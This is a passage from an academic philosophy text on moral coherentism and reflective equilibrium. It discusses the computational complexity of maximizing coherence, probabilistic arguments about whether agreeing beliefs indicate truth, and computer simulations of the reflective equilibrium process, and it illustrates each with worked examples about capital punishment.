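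Harman gives a different reason to doubt that people could monitor the process. He takes reasoning toward equilibrium to be largely unconscious, so he thinks people are aware only of its results and of the arguments they have with others or imagine having. When Irene is in the shower rehearsing a conversation with her brother, she is not observing the process that makes her say one thing rather than another.

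She could still examine the results by writing down her judgments and principles and looking for conflicts among them. But Harman thinks it is not normally rational to spend much effort checking one's beliefs for consistency, because the task is computationally intractable and people have other things to do. Even when a person finds a conflict, it may be sensible to leave it unresolved for a while.

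The feeling that everything fits is also a poor guide. Harman cites experiments in which people acting as jurors divided over the verdict in a difficult case. Those on each side ended up very confident, and their opinions about the evidence had shifted to match. He compares this to a drawing of a cube that suddenly seems to flip, because a small push can set off a chain of adjustments that makes the case look clear. This fragility leads him to doubt that equilibrium is a reliable way of reaching opinions. It equally gives Irene a reason not to infer from her confidence that her view is the most coherent one.

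Brink comes closest to an access requirement, since he thinks a justified believer must have reasons for thinking that beliefs like hers tend to be true. But of the philosophers in the table below, only Guarini requires a person to have a reason to accept that her view is more coherent than its rivals, and only for reflective justification. A dash in the table means that the author's position, as described here, includes no separate requirement.

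| | To hold a moral view | To argue for it |
|---|---|---|
| Guarini | A reason to accept that the view is more coherent than its rivals | The same reason, usable as a premise |
| Leite | The ability to justify the view | Answers to sensible doubts, but not to every bare "why?" |
| Rescorla | Justification that can rest on foundations she cannot defend | A defense of anything the other person challenges |
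| Hills | Testimony can be enough for knowledge, but the ideal is to grasp the reasons | The ability to explain the reasons in her own words |
| Setiya | Support from the facts of the case and, for knowledge, reliability that is no accident | No neutral proof that she is reliable |
| Shafer-Landau | Understanding of a self-evident principle, or a reliable way of judging cases | — |
| Timmons | No reasons for some beliefs, as long as no serious doubt arises | Answers to serious doubts |
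| Brink | Coherent beliefs, including beliefs about why views of this kind tend to be true | — |
| Sayre-McCord | Beliefs that support one another | — |
| Korsgaard | A motive that would survive her understanding it | — |
| Kelly and McGrath | Reasonable starting judgments, since equilibrium alone is not enough | — |
| Kauppinen and Hirvelä | Some justification that does not come from coherence, which coherence can increase | Reasons to offer others, which seeking equilibrium helps her find |
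| Beisbart and Brun | A close enough approach to an ideal equilibrium | — |

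## What has been proved about comparing, maximizing and trusting coherence

Guarini's argument relies on the claim that people cannot work out how coherent their moral views are. Comparing the coherence of two views that someone has already stated is fairly easy with pencil and paper. Showing that no possible rival is more coherent can be extremely hard, even for a computer. A person who managed both would still need a reason to think that coherence is related to truth.

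### Comparing two stated views

To compare two views by Thagard's measure, W, one adds up the weights of the constraints each view satisfies. A network of 100 propositions has at most 4,950 pairs, so a computer needs at most a few thousand additions for each view. Guarini's longer version of the Bernardo debate has 12 propositions and therefore at most 66 pairs, which a person could check by hand in an afternoon.

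Only constraints that link a proposition Irene and her brother dispute to one they agree about can affect the comparison between their views, so the others can also be skipped. A constraint between two propositions they agree about counts the same for both views. If they dispute both propositions, he rejects whatever she accepts and accepts whatever she rejects, so his view satisfies the constraint whenever hers does.

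In the small network from earlier, Irene opposes all executions while granting that they deter, and her brother wants Bernardo executed. They disagree about the principle against killing the defenceless (K), capital punishment (C) and Bernardo (B). They agree about deterrence (D) and the fixed starting point (S). Three constraints link the disputed propositions to the undisputed ones. Irene's view satisfies S–K, which has a weight of 3, and her brother's satisfies S–B and D–B, which have a weight of 1 each. She leads by 3 to 2, the same margin as between their full scores of 13 and 12. To compare their views, neither has to consider K–C and C–B, the two heaviest constraints in the network.

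This weakens the factual step in Guarini's argument. He asks how Irene could know that one set of beliefs is more coherent than another. To know this, she only has to compare how the disputed convictions connect with the ones she and her brother share, without searching through all the views that anyone might hold. People do something like this whenever they argue from common ground. She still needs weights, and if she and her brother share thousands of relevant beliefs, there may be too many connections to survey.

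### Showing that no rival is better

Irene would be making a much stronger claim if she said her view was the most coherent one possible. With 100 propositions, a computer that checked a billion of the 2¹⁰⁰ divisions every second would need about 40 trillion years. That rules out checking them one by one, but there might be a faster method. The proof that finding the most coherent division is NP-hard is a reason to think no method is fast in every case.

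Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, introduces the idea with a salad bar. A diner may love pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes separately but hate them together, so she can't just take every ingredient she likes and has to judge whole salads. Thirty ingredients make more than a billion salads, and imagining one per second would take her 34 years. Moral convictions interact in a similar way, since whether Irene should keep one depends on which others she keeps.

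Computer scientists usually call a problem *tractable* if some method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which anyone can check a proof of "yes" that quickly. "Is there a division with a W of at least 13?" belongs to NP, because the division itself is the proof. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Almost all computer scientists believe no such method exists, an assumption they write as P ≠ NP.

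Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that maximizing coherence is NP-hard by starting from another problem, MAX CUT. Imagine a host who wants to divide quarrelsome guests between two rooms so that as many quarrelling pairs as possible are apart. Mathematicians draw the guests as points and the quarrels as lines between them. The host could turn this into a coherence problem as follows:

1. Write down a proposition for each guest.
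2. Put a negative constraint with a weight of 1 between any two guests who quarrel, and use no positive constraints.
3. Find the most coherent division.
4. Send the "accepted" guests to one room and the "rejected" guests to the other.

A division satisfies a negative constraint exactly when it puts the two guests in different rooms, so W is the number of quarrelling pairs the host has separated. A fast method for maximizing coherence would therefore also solve MAX CUT quickly, and MAX CUT is NP-hard. The construction uses only conflicts of equal strength, so the difficulty does not come from weighing strong considerations against weak ones.

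If Irene's view is not the most coherent one, her brother can prove it by stating a more coherent one, and she can check his arithmetic. But computer scientists expect that, in general, there is no comparably short proof that a view is the most coherent one. In a large network, Irene's best evidence that hers is the most coherent may be that many people have looked for a more coherent view and nobody has found one.

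### Hard cases and ordinary cases

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. In *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, Millgram (1991) guessed that coherence would be intractable several years before Thagard and Verbeurgt proved it, but he also warned against concluding too much from such results. He says that the general version of almost any interesting problem in artificial intelligence is intractable, but people still solve interesting problems because the cases they meet have a helpful structure. For example, his beliefs about the corner grocery store bear on his beliefs about East Asian politics only because he buys his newspaper there, so he can ignore the store once he is sure that he has a real copy of *The New York Times*.

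A computer can find the most coherent division of even 100 propositions. Franz Rendl, Giovanni Rinaldi and Angelika Wiegele reported in 2010 that their program could solve any MAX CUT problem with up to 100 points in a reasonable time and prove that its answer was the best. It rules out huge numbers of divisions at once. The program also accepts lines with negative weights, which can stand for positive constraints, so the same method works for coherence.

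In a small network, a person can sometimes do the same thing by reasoning. Irene can show that nothing beats her 13 without listing all 16 divisions. The weights in her network add up to 15. If she accepts S, then to satisfy S–K, K–C and C–B she must accept K and C and reject B. But satisfying S–B requires accepting B, so at least one of these four constraints must fail.

- If S–K, K–C or C–B fails, she loses at least 3, and W is at most 12.
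- If only S–B fails, she loses 1 and rejects B. D cannot then match both S, which she accepts, and B, which she rejects, so she loses at least 1 more. W is at most 13.

So an unaided person can sometimes know that her view is the most coherent one, given the weights. How often she can know this depends on how moral beliefs actually connect. Millgram suspects that real belief systems have evolved too messily for people to count on a convenient structure. He points out that Harman, who wanted people to revise their beliefs by comparing coherence, gave no reason to expect such a structure.

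### Getting close to the best

Because maximizing coherence is intractable, Thagard and Verbeurgt use fast methods that may miss the best division. They describe three such methods besides the neural network.

The simplest method goes through the propositions one at a time, accepting or rejecting each according to which choice satisfies more weight so far. The result depends on the order. If Irene starts from S and considers K, C, B and D in turn, she ends up opposing all executions. If she considers B, D, C and K instead, she ends up wanting Bernardo executed, even though the weights are the same. Thagard and Verbeurgt do not recommend this method, but they suggest that it may partly describe people with limited attention and memory.

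The *greedy* method starts from a random division and keeps making whichever single change raises W the most, until no change helps. In Irene's network, it ends at her view from 8 of the 16 possible starting points and at her brother's from the other 8. Running it ten times and keeping the best result would almost certainly find the division with a W of 13, but in a large network the results alone wouldn't show whether a better division existed.

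The last method comes with a guarantee. Michel Goemans and David Williamson invented it for MAX CUT in 1994, and Thagard and Verbeurgt show that it works for coherence as well:

1. Give each proposition an arrow of length 1, which can point in any direction in a space of many dimensions. A positive constraint earns its full weight if its two arrows point the same way, nothing if they point in opposite directions, and something in between otherwise. For a negative constraint it is the other way round.
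2. Find the arrows with the highest total score. Unlike the original problem, this one is tractable.
3. Slice the space in half at random through the point where the arrows start. Accept the propositions whose arrows are on the same side as S's, and reject the others.

If the arrows of a negative constraint are at an angle θ, the constraint adds (1 − cos θ)/2 of its weight to the arrows' score in the second step, and the random slice separates the arrows with probability θ/π. This probability is always at least 0.878 times that fraction, and the same bound holds for positive constraints. So the average W from random slices is at least 0.878 times the arrows' score. That score is at least as high as the best W, because accepting or rejecting each proposition is equivalent to placing all the arrows along one line.

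A result within 12.2% of the best score can still differ greatly from the best division. In Irene's case, the guaranteed level is 0.878 × 13, or about 11.4, and three divisions score more than that. One is her own view. The other two both score 12, or 92% of the best. One of these differs from her view only by denying that executions deter. The other is her brother's view, which reverses her verdicts on the principle, on capital punishment and on Bernardo. The two have the same score, even though the first is much closer to her view. A better algorithm cannot remove this problem completely, because Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing more than 16/17 of the best score, about 94%, is NP-hard for MAX CUT.

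Millgram turned this into an objection to Thagard and Verbeurgt in *Coherence: The Price of the Ticket* (2000). Even if the most coherent theory is true, a theory that is almost as coherent may have very little in common with it, so we have no reason to think that the less coherent theory is even approximately true. Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025), in *Chapter 6*, the coherence chapter of a textbook on modeling the mind, make the general mathematical point that a division with nearly the highest W can be arbitrarily different from the best one. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee an answer that differs from the best on at most some fixed number of propositions.

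In *Coherence: The Price Is Right* (2012), Thagard takes Millgram to be complaining that the theory does not guarantee that the most coherent available view is true. He replies that it nevertheless meets the philosophical, computational and psychological requirements for building theories of knowledge and ethics. A theory of justification need not guarantee truth, but Millgram's problem also arises for someone who cares only about justification. If the most coherent view is the justified one, a person whose view is 92% as coherent may hold the opposite of what she would be justified in believing. Thagard could say that justification comes in degrees and that her view is 92% as justified. Then Irene and her brother would be almost equally justified, which may well be right, but it would disappoint anyone who hoped that coherence would settle their dispute.

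Unlike the neural network, Goemans and Williamson's method gives Irene an upper limit on how well any rival view could score. For her network, the highest score the arrows can reach is about 13.4. Since all her weights are whole numbers, no division can beat her 13. In a large network the limit will often be too loose to prove that a view is the best, but it still shows how much better another view could be.

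### Limits on checking one's own beliefs

If no method always finds the most coherent view quickly, it is unclear how people's brains could do so. Van Rooij and Wright, in *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, present Thagard and Verbeurgt with a dilemma. Either people do not maximize coherence, or real-life problems have some special property that makes maximizing it easy, and a theorist must say what that property is. Van Rooij and Wright complain that Thagard and Verbeurgt neither accept the first option nor identify such a property, but instead offer approximate methods. A method that sometimes misses the best division cannot explain how people find it in those cases. If Irene's brain used the greedy method and started in the wrong place, it would stop at executing Bernardo, and she would not have maximized coherence.

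This objection applies to a description of how people think, so someone could still hold that maximum coherence is the ideal and that people fall short of it. That position is harder for Thagard to defend, because he wants his models to describe good human reasoning as well as prescribe it. The dilemma also affects Bailey's reply to Guarini, which helps only people whose brains do settle on the most coherent beliefs. If brains often settle on something else, many people fail the first of the four demands, and whether they need access to their coherence hardly matters.

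Christopher Cherniak had earlier raised a similar problem about logical consistency, which most coherentists think coherence requires. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), he imagines a computer that tests a set of beliefs for consistency with a truth table, checking each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even after 20 billion years, it would not have finished the table for 138 logically independent propositions.

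Hilary Kornblith used such limits against coherentism in *The Unattainability of Coherence* (1989). He argued that justified beliefs should be sensitive to whatever justifies them, and people's beliefs can hardly be sensitive to the coherence of everything they believe if their brains cannot compute it. Irene might have propositional justification because her beliefs happen to cohere, but she would lack doxastic justification because she does not hold them on that basis.

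Alvin Goldman criticizes internalism instead. In *Internalism Exposed* (1999), he observes that internalists often require access because they want justification to guide people when they decide what to believe. A person can be guided only by what she can find out before she has to decide, and Cherniak's example suggests that she cannot find out in time whether a large set of beliefs is even consistent. So internalists who keep the access requirement must stop counting coherence and many other logical relations as things that justify beliefs.

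Cherniak's truth table, like Guarini's for 100 cases, makes the difficulty look worse than it is, since programs routinely test far larger sets of ordinary sentences by other methods. This doesn't undermine Goldman's argument, which depends only on what people can do in the time they have. Nobody can check thousands of her own beliefs against each other before deciding what to think about Bernardo. An internalist can reply that a person need only be able to do this in principle, but a check she will never finish cannot guide her. Those who require only access to a belief's grounds avoid the problem.

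Like coherentism, other theories in ethics set ideals that nobody can be sure of reaching. Stenseke surveys the computational problems posed by consequentialism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics, and finds that most are intractable. For example, an agent who wants the best consequences has to choose among a rapidly growing number of possible plans, while one who follows rules may have to predict how others will act or work out what the rules logically imply. Stenseke concludes that a perfect moral machine is impossible and that any real one must trade some quality for speed. Even if nobody can calculate which action is best, utilitarians do not usually infer that no action is best. Coherentists can likewise say that some view is the most coherent even if nobody can identify it, as long as they do not also require people to identify it.

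### Reversing every verdict

Van Rooij and Wright also object that every division ties with its exact reverse. Irene's network needed the fixed element S because of this tie. They conclude that, under Thagard and Verbeurgt's theory, a person is as justified in believing any statement true as in believing it false.

With S fixed, reversing Irene's other four verdicts lowers her score from 13 to 9. Blokpoel and van Rooij describe a variant that also breaks the tie, in which she may reject her starting points but loses their weight if she does.

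Both solutions work only for beliefs that are connected to the starting points. If Irene adds two propositions about the treatment of animals that support each other but have no links to anything else in the network, accepting both will score the same as rejecting both. Even for connected beliefs, only the weights on S's links make her view score higher than its mirror image. If her initial convictions about killing and punishment have no credibility, the fact that they break the tie is no reason to prefer the result.

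### Whether agreement among beliefs is evidence of truth

Even so, convictions that are worthless individually might seem to gain some worth by agreeing. In 1946, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis compared beliefs to witnesses. If several unreliable witnesses tell the same story without having talked to each other, we tend to believe them. Lewis thought each report must have at least a little credibility to begin with. BonJour thought this was unnecessary, because if the witnesses are independent, the best explanation of their agreement will eventually be that they are telling the truth.

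A calculation supports Lewis. Suppose Forbes is guilty in 100 of 1,000 similar cases, so the probability of his guilt is 10%. Two witnesses each name him 30% of the time, whether or not he is guilty, and neither influences the other. Both name him in 9 of the 100 cases in which he is guilty (0.3 × 0.3 × 100) and in 81 of the 900 in which he is innocent. So he is guilty in 9 of the 90 cases in which both name him, which is still 10%.

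Now suppose that each witness names Forbes 60% of the time if he is guilty and 20% of the time if he is not. One report naming him raises the probability of his guilt from 10% to 25%. Two raise it to 50%, because in 1,000 such cases both witnesses would name him in 36 of the 100 where he is guilty and 36 of the 900 where he is innocent.

In 1997, Michael Huemer proved that two agreeing reports leave the probability of a claim unchanged if each report alone leaves it unchanged and the reports are independent once we fix whether the claim is true. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson 2002) extends the proof to reports that fit together without being identical, such as "Robert has a gun" and "Robert is a professional criminal". The extension matters for coherentists because a person's beliefs usually support one another without repeating one another.

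BonJour might say that the calculation leaves out the most important thing, which is that agreement should make us think better of the witnesses. Olsson later built a model that allows for this, and Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, works through it. Either the witnesses all saw the crime and report it perfectly, or they are all guessing at random. If r is the probability that they saw it, f is the initial probability that Forbes did it, and n witnesses name him, then the probability that he is guilty becomes

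(r + (1 − r)fⁿ) / (r + (1 − r)fⁿ⁻¹)

Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects, so that f is 1%.

| Witnesses who name Forbes | Probability of guilt if they are certainly guessing (r = 0) | Probability of guilt if there is a 1% chance that they saw the crime (r = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 51% |
| 3 | 1% | 99% |

The right-hand column makes BonJour's intuition easy to understand, since the first report barely changes anything and the agreement of three is nearly conclusive. But the agreement is nearly conclusive only because r is above zero, which means that the first report has some effect too.

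If Irene has even a weak reason to think that her moral convictions respond to what is right and wrong, their agreement can be strong evidence, just as agreement among witnesses can be when there is some reason to think they saw what happened. Without any such reason, the agreement of her convictions is no evidence, as Kelly and McGrath's example of the would-be killer with perfectly coherent beliefs suggests.

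The convictions must also be reasonably independent, and this is a problem for reflective equilibrium in particular. Lewis remarked that unreliable witnesses do not serve the truth by getting together and adjusting their stories until they agree. Someone seeking equilibrium adjusts her own judgments and principles in the same way. If Irene drops her verdict on Bernardo because it clashes with her principle, her remaining beliefs agree partly because she dropped it. The agreement among her convictions before she adjusted them is better evidence. Agreement with people from other times and places whose convictions did not come from the same upbringing would be better still.

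### Whether more coherence means more truth

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), argue that no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of claims is more likely to be true, even if the sets are alike in every other respect. Such a guarantee is a more modest result that coherentists might hope for.

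An example shows how the argument works. In each of two cases, three independent witnesses make one statement each. Before anyone hears them, the probabilities are:

| | All three true | Exactly one false | Exactly two false | All three false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 10% | 30% | 0% | 60% |
| Case 2 | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0% |

Let x be how likely a witness is to make her statement if it is false, divided by how likely she is to make it if it is true. A reliable witness has a low x. If a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the four probabilities in a row, then after the witnesses have spoken, the probability that all three statements are true is

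a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

If x is 0.1, this comes to 77% in the first case and 79% in the second. If x is 0.5, it comes to 31% and 27%. Suppose that coherence depends only on the statements and how probable they are together, and not on how reliable the witnesses are. Then whichever set we call more coherent is the less probable one at one of these two levels of reliability. If we call them equally coherent, coherence doesn't explain the difference in probability at either level.

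Huemer (2011), in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, defends coherentists against this argument and his own earlier one, although he still finds coherentism implausible. He thinks other things are equal only if each statement in one set starts out as probable as the corresponding statement in the other. The example doesn't meet this condition, since the statements' average initial probability is 30% in the first case and 47% in the second. Olsson had already criticized a similar proposal by Tomoji Shogenji, arguing that fixing how probable the statements are individually also limits how coherent they can be, so the two are not really separate factors. Huemer also denies that coherence depends only on content, because two witnesses who independently say the same thing support each other in a way that one witness saying it twice does not.

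Huemer replies to his own theorem that coherentists need not accept its definition of independence. Suppose that Forbes is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and that each witness names him half the time whether or not he is guilty. Suppose also that the probability that both name him is 40% if he is guilty and only 10% if he is innocent. Each report alone is no evidence of his guilt, but when both witnesses name him, the probability that he is guilty rises from 50% to 80%. But on the same numbers, the probability that *neither* names him is also 40% if he is guilty and 10% if he is innocent, so it would be equally good evidence of his guilt if neither did. Huemer shows that some version of this problem always arises.

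To avoid it, he redefines a report with no credibility of its own as one that leaves the probability unchanged when the other witness does *not* agree. This makes the coherentist's claims consistent, but it concedes nearly everything to Lewis. Suppose two independent witnesses are each right 80% of the time. If one names Forbes and the other doesn't, their reports cancel out, so by the new definition neither has any credibility alone. Yet anyone who heard only one of them, and didn't know what the other would say, would have good reason to believe her.

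Poston tries another way to rescue BonJour. He grants Huemer's theorem, but he argues that learning that reports fit together can change one's view of whether each was evidence in the first place. He compares this to assuming a coin is fair and then getting 723 heads in 1,000 tosses. He also gives an example from his own life. He saw an odd shadow in his two-year-old son's room one night. A day later the boy said something like "snake", and a few days after that his six-year-old sister said that it was a snake. Poston had thought nothing of each event separately, but together they made him search the room, and he found a snake.

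The story is convincing, but it supports coherentism less than it seems to. In the model above, someone who gives a single report no weight must be certain that the witnesses are guessing, and ordinary Bayesian updating can never make her less certain. Poston therefore needs a different rule, which lets a person use her underlying standards of evidence to revise what she took for granted. By those standards, the children's remarks were presumably weak evidence all along. Likewise, if Irene is impressed by how well her moral feelings agree, she probably never thought they were worthless as evidence.

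### Thagard's argument from science

In *Coherence, Truth, and the Development of Scientific Knowledge*, Thagard (2006) thinks probability is the wrong tool for connecting coherence with truth. He argues that frequencies do not apply to scientific theories, that degrees of belief may have little to do with how the world is, and that realistic cases require far more conditional probabilities than anyone has. He looks for a connection in the history of science instead.

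That history is discouraging at first. In the 18th century, chemists explained burning and rusting by the release of a substance they called phlogiston. Their theory was false, but it was the most coherent account of the evidence until Lavoisier's oxygen theory replaced it in the 1780s. Thagard also mentions Osama bin Laden, whose beliefs were highly coherent for him and his followers.

Thagard thinks that the theories that last also broaden and deepen. A theory *broadens* when it explains new kinds of facts, as the phlogiston theory did when chemists extended it from burning to rusting. It *deepens* when scientists discover an underlying mechanism that explains why the theory works and have independent evidence for that mechanism. The germ theory of disease deepened when biologists found out how viruses enter cells and copy themselves. Nobody found a mechanism underlying phlogiston. Thagard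 concludes that if a theory is the most coherent one available, and has both broadened and deepened over time, it is probably at least approximately true. He allows for exceptions, and he treats Newton's theory of gravity as approximately true even though it fails slightly for the orbit of Mercury.

This argument seems hard to extend to ethics. Thagard can test his generalization because scientists largely agree on which past theories were false, but Guarini has pointed out that ethics has no comparable stock of settled disputes. It is also unclear what would count as deepening a moral principle. Psychologists might discover the mechanism that makes people recoil from killing someone defenceless, but this would explain why Irene holds her principle, not why it is true.

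Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest that some of the objectivity of science can carry over to ethical judgments that depend on facts. Irene's network contains one factual claim, that execution deters murder. Criminologists could deepen it by finding out how potential murderers respond to the risk of execution, but Irene and her brother already agree that execution deters murder.

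## Computer simulations of reaching reflective equilibrium

Philosophers' usual descriptions of the search for reflective equilibrium give Irene no rule for deciding when to give up a principle and when to give up a verdict. Thagard's network has a formula, but it treats principles and verdicts alike. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) treats them separately and turns the process of adjusting each to fit the other into steps a computer can carry out. Researchers have since run these steps many thousands of times to see where they lead and whether people who followed them would end up agreeing.

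### A score for commitments and theories

The model starts with a fixed *pool* of sentences about some topic, including the negation of each. A list of valid arguments determines which sentences follow from which. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. She may have no view on some sentences, and her commitments may conflict in ways she has not noticed, but she never accepts both a sentence and its negation. Her *theory* is a consistent set of sentences from the pool that serve as her principles. The theory's *content* is everything that follows from these principles, including the principles themselves.

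Three measures assess how good a combination of commitments and theory is:

- *Account* (A) is how closely the commitments match the content of the theory.
- *Systematicity* (S) is how few principles the theory needs for the content it has.
- *Faithfulness* (F) is how much the person has kept of the commitments she started with.

The overall score is their weighted sum,

Z = α_A A + α_S S + α_F F

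where the three weights add up to 1. The measures are

A = 1 − (a/N)², S = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², F = 1 − (f/N)²

N is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations. To get a, one adds 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each sentence that the theory implies but the person has no view on. The theory has p principles and a content of c sentences. The number of initial commitments that the person has dropped or reversed is f. A theory without principles gets 0 for systematicity. The highest possible Z is 1.

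The person begins with her initial commitments. She chooses the theory that gives the highest Z with those commitments, then the commitments that give the highest Z with that theory, then a new theory, and so on. If several options tie, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random. She stops when neither kind of revision changes anything, which Beisbart and colleagues call a *fixed point*. A *global optimum* is a combination of commitments and theory with the highest possible Z, given her initial commitments.

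### One run of the model

Beisbart and colleagues illustrate the model with seven sentences that have no particular meaning. Their example is easier to follow if the sentences are about killing and punishment:

1. The state must never kill a defenceless person.
2. Every criminal should get a punishment exactly as severe as the crime.
3. It is wrong to shoot prisoners of war.
4. It is wrong to execute a murderer who has repented.
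5. It is wrong to execute shoplifters.
6. Bernardo should be executed.
7. It is wrong to let a major fraudster off with a warning.

Given some obvious background facts, sentence 1 implies 3, 4, 5 and the negation of 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6, 7 and the negation of 4. So 1 and 2 cannot both be true. Suppose that Irene, when she was younger and more confused, accepted sentences 3 to 7 and had no view on the two general principles, 1 and 2. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness.

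| Step | What Irene does | Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopts 2 and 3 as her principles | 0.970 |
| 2 | Accepts 2, and now rejects 1 and 4 | 0.987 |
| 3 | Drops 3 from her principles | 0.991 |
| 4 | Gives up her view on 3 | 0.992 |
| 5 and 6 | Changes nothing | 0.992 |

She adopts sentence 3 as a principle and drops it two steps later because of the squares in the formulas, which mean that a mismatch reduces account more when there are already others. In step 1, her theory fits her commitments badly, and by leaving out sentence 3 she would lose about 0.030 in account and gain 0.011 in systematicity. By step 3 everything else fits, so she loses only 0.007 in account by leaving it out, for the same gain in systematicity.

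Irene ends up with the single principle that punishments should match crimes. She wants Bernardo executed, no longer thinks it wrong to execute murderers who repent, and no longer has a view on shooting prisoners of war. Most people would sooner doubt the principle than lose their conviction about prisoners of war. The model counts all initial commitments equally, so Irene cannot hold that conviction more firmly than the others. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that one could easily add weights for individual commitments.

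In step 1, principles 1 and 7 would have scored the same as 2 and 3, so Irene picked at random. Had she picked the other pair, she would have ended up accepting the principle against killing the defenceless, opposing Bernardo's execution, and having no view on fraudsters. Both endings score 0.992, and no other combination does better. So even if Irene knew she had reached a global optimum, she could not tell someone with the opposite verdict on Bernardo that her view was more coherent than theirs.

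### Stopping short of the best state

Beisbart and colleagues prove that no step lowers the person's score, Z. At each step, she could keep what she has, so she changes it only for something better. They also prove that the process always stops. Each change raises her score, so she can never return to an earlier combination of commitments and theory, and there are only finitely many combinations.

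They do not prove that she stops at a global optimum, and often she does not. Suppose Irene starts with the same five verdicts but gives account a weight of 0.8 and the other two measures 0.1 each. The best theory is now the list of her five verdicts, each serving as a separate principle. These principles imply that sentences 1 and 2 are false, so she rejects those too. Her score is then 0.967, and no change to her theory alone or to her commitments alone would raise it. But if she adopted 2 and 3 as her principles and reversed her verdict on repentant murderers, she would score 0.996. She never finds this combination, because she would have to change her theory and her commitments at the same time.

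Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the model on a large scale in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. Their *Introduction* compares the possible combinations to the squares of a chessboard, with a row for each set of commitments and a column for each theory. Irene can look along her whole row or column, but cannot see the rest of the board.

So someone can follow the method without a mistake and still be unable to tell whether a better view was open to her. If Irene stops at 0.967, everything she has checked looks just as it would at a global optimum. Z never exceeds 1, so she knows that no rival view scores more than 0.033 higher. But even a rival within that margin may disagree with her about whether to execute people who have repented.

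Whether this threatens her justification depends on a question that Beisbart and colleagues leave open. A *proceduralist* holds that people are justified if they follow the right rules, wherever the rules lead. A *consequentialist* about justification holds that the rules matter only as a means to good states. (This is separate from consequentialism in ethics.) Irene could often know that she had followed the rules, so proceduralism makes the access requirement fairly easy to meet. If being justified means having reached a global optimum, she may be justified without being able to tell, or unjustified despite having followed the method fully. Beisbart and colleagues find the consequentialist reading more plausible at first sight and mostly adopt it.

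Lohse (2024), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, treats reflective equilibrium as a test of whether a belief is justified. A belief passes if it *could* have resulted from the process of reaching equilibrium, no matter how the person actually came by it. Irene might pass this test without ever having compared a principle with a verdict, and without knowing that the test exists.

### How often the process finds the best state

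In their own tests, Beisbart and colleagues kept the arguments linking the seven sentences and tried 500 random sets of initial commitments. The process stopped at a global optimum 95% of the time. When they kept the four sets of initial commitments from their examples and varied the weights at random, it did so 88% of the time.

Freivogel and Cacean used a much wider range of cases. They generated 200 random networks of arguments with six to nine sentences each, not counting negations, and combined them with random initial commitments and 36 settings of the weights. In half of their runs, they removed the squares from the model's formulas because they saw no good reason for them. In half of the runs, the simulated person could change her view on only one sentence at a time, instead of considering every possible theory or every possible set of commitments at each step. Combining these changes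 gave four variants of the model, and there were 576,000 set-ups in all.

They also counted how often the process reached a *full equilibrium*, a global optimum in which the person's theory implies everything she accepts and nothing else. In the table, the first two columns of figures come from their chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points* and the last from *Full RE States*. They count each distinct fixed point of a set-up once.

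| Variant | Fixed points that are global optima | Global optima that the process reaches | Fixed points that are full equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, wide search (the original) | 76% | 49% | 9% |
| No squares, wide search | 73% | 33% | 24% |
| Squares, one change at a time | 33% | 27% | 5% |
| No squares, one change at a time | 45% | 14% | 20% |

The last variant does better if one counts every run instead, which gives more weight to fixed points that more runs reach. Of its runs, 54% end at a global optimum and 48% in a full equilibrium. The other figures change little.

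Even among the global optima, only about 12% were full equilibria with the squares and 28% without them, so poor searching is not the main reason full equilibria are rare. Often the best available compromise leaves some commitments outside the theory. Freivogel and Cacean point out that this may be acceptable, for instance if justification comes in degrees or if someone only wants to understand a subject better.

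Real people revise their views piecemeal, so the variants that allow one change at a time are the most realistic, and they usually find the best state less often. The share of their fixed points that are global optima also falls as the pool of sentences grows, while it stays roughly stable for the wide search. But realistic cases need the piecemeal search. In their *Summary*, Freivogel and Cacean mention a 25-sentence reconstruction of Judith Thomson's article on trolley cases, in which saving five people means that one person dies. A person searching widely would have to consider about 850 billion sets of commitments every time she revised them. Freivogel and Cacean warn that their small pools give no solid basis for predicting results for larger ones.

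These percentages are averages over all the weights, and the results vary greatly with the weights. The process tends to find a global optimum more often when account has a low weight and systematicity a high one. When systematicity outweighs account, the piecemeal variant without squares does as well as the two wide searches.

The weights also determine what kind of view is best. In *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, an appendix, Freivogel and Cacean prove two results about the variants without squares. If account outweighs faithfulness, every global optimum is a full equilibrium, so the person gives up any conviction that her theory does not imply. If faithfulness outweighs account, she keeps all her initial convictions. Irene might set the two weights at 0.31 and 0.29 with no strong reason not to reverse them, yet this choice would determine whether she could keep an awkward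 verdict about Bernardo that her theory did not support. As with Thagard's network, someone has to choose the weights before running the calculation.

### Whether different people reach the same equilibrium

Kelly and McGrath doubted that people who start with different judgments would end up agreeing. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) argue that even people with the same starting point can easily diverge.

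In their quite different model, a case is a string of answers to yes-or-no questions. For killings, the questions might be whether the victim is defenceless, whether the victim objects, whether the killing is deliberate and whether the victim is innocent. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is how many answers may differ from those of the central case. Simulated people go through the cases one by one and decide whether each falls under the rule. Some cases come with an intuition. When it clashes with the rule, a person can change the central case or the tolerance, suppress the intuition, or postpone the decision.

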